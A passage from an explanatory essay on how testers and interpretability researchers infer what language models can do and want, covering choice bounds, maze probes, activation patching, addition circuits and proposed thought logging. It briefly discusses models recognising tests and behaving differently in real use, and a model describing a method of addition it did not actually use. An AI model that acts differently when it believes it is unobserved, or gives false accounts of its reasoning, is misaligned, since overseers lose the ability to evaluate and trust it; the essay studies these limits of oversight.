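In this simple case, where the agent knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out A if and only if

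P_B(well, z) > P_A(well, z) + 1 − P_A(z)

Here z means that a patient's blood pressure was already at the new level during the observations. The left side is the worst B could do in the new setting, and the right side is the best A could do. In the example, 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had already been at level 1, with 80% of all patients at that level and doing well on B, and 30% at that level and doing well on A. Then 0.8 is greater than 0.3 + 0.1, so the observer can be sure that the agent will not choose A.

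Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of world models it could have. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any treatment if the agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what.

To apply this result about choices, the observer needs to know the agent's goal. If the agent is pursuing something other than the observed measure of success, and the observer doesn't know how the two are related, behaviour puts no limit on what the agent may do. Knowing the relationship restores part of the limit. In the example, the agent may expect B's success rate to be as much as 40 percentage points below A's. If the agent's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time when the observed measure counts a patient as being well, this bound widens to 64 points.

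Real language models sample their outputs and make mistakes, so they don't always choose the best action. When Bellot and colleagues relax some of their assumptions, the range of possible choices widens. Their pessimistic results should therefore apply to language models too, but their guarantees may not.

The same inequality shows why test recognition is so hard to deal with. Let z mean that the agent is in real use. If nearly all the observations come from tests, P_A(z) is close to zero, and the condition is almost impossible to meet.

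### What testers know about people

When a ten-year-old gets 20 varied sums right, her teacher can safely conclude that she can add. The conclusion is safe because the teacher knows that children cannot memorise thousands of sums, and that a child who can add three-digit numbers can nearly always add two-digit ones. Neither is certain for a language model. It has processed far more text than any child has read, and a model that writes good essays may miscount the letters in a word.

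Harding and Sharadin credit a reviewer with the point that models are too opaque for testers to make the assumptions they make about people, even if the test is the same. This becomes less of a problem as researchers learn more about models. For example, experiments on word overlap have already shown testers one shortcut to look for. But such knowledge can become outdated, since the next model may have different weaknesses.

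Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that principles of human psychology may mislead us about AI systems. But he expects at least one to carry over: a system with a desire will do what it believes will satisfy that desire. He thinks this is plausibly part of what it means to have beliefs and desires.

### A map of the maze inside the network

At each layer, a network computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict something about the input from the activations alone. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, whose moves through the mazes had mostly followed a shortest path.

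They recorded the model's activations just before and just after its written reasoning. For each square in a maze, the probe took the activations and the square's coordinates and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Together, the predictions formed a map of the maze.

Before the model began reasoning, the probe labelled roughly 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% in mazes 11 squares wide. It labelled the goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the maze, but also gave the same label to several squares nearby. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest mazes. The probe was much less reliable about walls. A simpler probe, which could only take weighted sums of the activations, labelled only 39.1% of squares correctly in the 11-square mazes, so either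 the model stores the map in a complicated form or the more powerful probe works out part of the map itself.

After reasoning, the map was harder to recover, and accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The next move became easier to recover. Arghal and colleagues trained another network to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. These are some results for the best version:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
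|---|---|---|
| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Next five moves all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

The prediction network had to output all ten moves at once. Otherwise it could have predicted later moves from earlier ones, and its success would have been weaker evidence about the model. Making the network larger did not consistently improve its predictions, which is some evidence that it was not solving the maze by itself.

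Arghal and colleagues compare these results with random guessing, which would predict one move correctly 25% of the time and five moves about 0.1% of the time. The second figure makes 7.3% look more impressive than it is. A path through a maze often continues in the same direction for several squares, so guessing five moves to the right would be correct more than 0.1% of the time.

They interpret the change after reasoning as a shift from representing the surroundings to choosing the next move. This is plausible, but a probe can also fail because the information has moved to other tokens or taken a form the probe cannot read.

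Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded map to test whether the model's moves made sense given what it seemed to represent. Across the five maze sizes, an average of 82.5% of moves followed a shortest path on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

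The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. About 87% of the model's moves were right in the real maze, so the real maze predicted them better than the decoded map did. In the smallest mazes, 48% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, but 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze. In the largest mazes, the figures were 60% and 61%. Probe errors could produce the same pattern. Some wrong moves would also be right by chance on any slightly different map, and a comparison with randomly distorted maps would show how many.

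The model's moves matched the decoded map better when the researchers considered the three, five or ten most likely positions for the agent and the goal. They then matched the decoded map more closely than the real maze. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct, so the closer match does not show that the model was planning with an uncertain map.

### Information that the network may not use

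A probe can find information in a network's activations that plays no part in producing the answer. For example, it might be able to tell whether 23 + 34 is a multiple of three, even though adding the numbers doesn't require this.

Chalmers distinguishes two ideas that philosophers use to explain what an internal state represents: *information*, or what the state correlates with, and *use*, or what the state leads the system to do. Probes mainly measure information, so to learn about use, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes.

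Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, then used a probe to decode the position of the pieces from its activations. When they altered the activations so that the probe would find a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network's moves suited the altered board. This is much better evidence that the network uses its map of the board than the probe's success alone.

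Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with pairs of small mazes that differed in where the agent or the goal was. They chose pairs in which no move was right for both mazes and the model had moved correctly in each. They then copied activations from the model's run on one maze into its run on the other. If those activations held the information the model used, it should have switched to the move that was right for the maze they came from.

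Replacing activations at a single layer did not change the move in any of 456 runs. Replacing them at all layers at once did change it, but only at some positions in the text. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it stayed the same in all 144 runs.

Replacing every layer's activations for the tokens that describe the maze comes close to giving the model the other maze to read, so the changed move is not surprising. The failures at single layers don't show that the map is unused, since the network may spread the information over many layers. Arghal and colleagues found states that correlate with the goal's position, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that these states cause the model to move towards it.

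A successful intervention shows that changing a state *can* affect the output. But the altered activations may be unlike any that arise in normal use, and then the effect is weaker evidence of what the network ordinarily does.

### Adding by other methods

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They found that it added numbers using separate pathways, with one estimating the sum and another working out the last digit. For 36 + 59, if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the other pathway gives a last digit of 5, the answer has to be 95.

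When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding in columns and carrying. That description would have misled a tester. Text that explains addition usually describes this method, and a model can reproduce the explanation without using the method. Chalmers cites other research in which models gave false reasons for their answers in their written reasoning.

This model is adding by the definition used so far, because the task does not specify a method. Combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit gives the right answer whenever the estimate is close enough. If the task were to add by carrying, the model would not be doing it, but a tester who saw only right answers could not tell.

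The internal evidence also helps testers interpret mistakes. Suppose a model outputs 67 for 23 + 34. This looks like a slip in the tens column, but an estimate that is slightly too high would produce the same error. If a model adds by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, many of its wrong answers should be off by exactly ten. A tester can check this without looking inside the model again.

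*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models solve arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each contribute a little. The paper sorts individual neurons by the rules they fit. For example, one neuron that mostly promotes outputs such as "5", "05" and "005" is classified under two rules, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results from 4 to 6.

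The rules are a way of adding, however untidy, if together they produce the sum for every query the model will receive. No single rule has to add anything, just as no single step of the school method adds two long numbers. If the rules don't cover some sums, the model may do something else on those.

The method matters more when a tester wants to predict answers to new sums. A procedure that carries digits from column to column should work on numbers longer than any the tester has tried, as long as the network can keep repeating it, but a collection of rules about particular ranges and patterns may not. Looking inside the network can therefore reduce doubt about untried sums, because the tester can see whether an exception would need a special mechanism or only a missing rule.

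Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a model only to add six-digit numbers, worked out the algorithm it used, and copied the relevant parts into a larger model. They then trained the larger model on a mix of 80% subtraction and 20% addition questions, and found that it used the copied parts for both. Someone who knows the whole algorithm can check how it handles each kind of carry, whereas a random sample of sums may miss some. Nobody has a comparable account of everything a general-purpose language model does.

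### A log of a model's beliefs and goals

Knowing how a network adds does not tell us whether a chatbot wants something. Chalmers proposes that researchers try to read a system's *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes towards claims about the world, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to win a game. His long-term aim is *thought logging*, a system that would use the facts about a network's computation to list the network's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

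A list of the concepts active in a network would not be enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The network's attitude toward what it represents also matters. A system that believes banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that aims to refuse that group loans.

One objection is that AI systems have no minds and so cannot believe or want anything. Chalmers replies that researchers can use a broader notion that does not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Like Harding and Sharadin's thin notion of trying, this broader notion lets researchers continue their work without first settling whether models have minds.

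Chalmers also replies to the objection that a complete causal account makes goals redundant. He grants that such an account may predict better, but argues that it would miss generalisations that are easy to see when we describe a system in terms of goals. He therefore wants both kinds of explanation.

The available methods fall well short of a thought log:

| Method | What it can find | Main difficulties |
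|---|---|---|
| Probes | Whether the network carries information about a chosen claim | Researchers need a probe for each claim, or for each of its parts, and examples in which they know whether the claim is true |
| Editing stored facts | Where a change alters what the model outputs about a fact | Each fact needs its own search, and an edit may not carry over to related questions |
| Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a few active features out of millions | Features that respond to topics such as the Golden Gate Bridge | They mostly find concepts, not whole claims or attitudes |
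| Written reasoning | Claims and goals stated in words | It can be false, and it leaves much out |

An example that Chalmers discusses shows the difficulty with editing. Researchers changed a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could normally answer in both directions, so it is unclear whether the edit created a belief or only a strong link from one phrase to another.

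To infer a network's attitudes from its computations, researchers also need to know what gives an internal state its content, and Chalmers notes that philosophers have no complete theory of this. On the most popular theories, content depends partly on the system's surroundings, so the network's weights and activations may not be enough to determine it.

Researchers can train a probe on mazes because they know where the goal square is. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to attitudes such as goals without independent information about them. To train a probe for goals, researchers would need examples in which they already knew what the model was pursuing, and they would have to get most of those from its behaviour.
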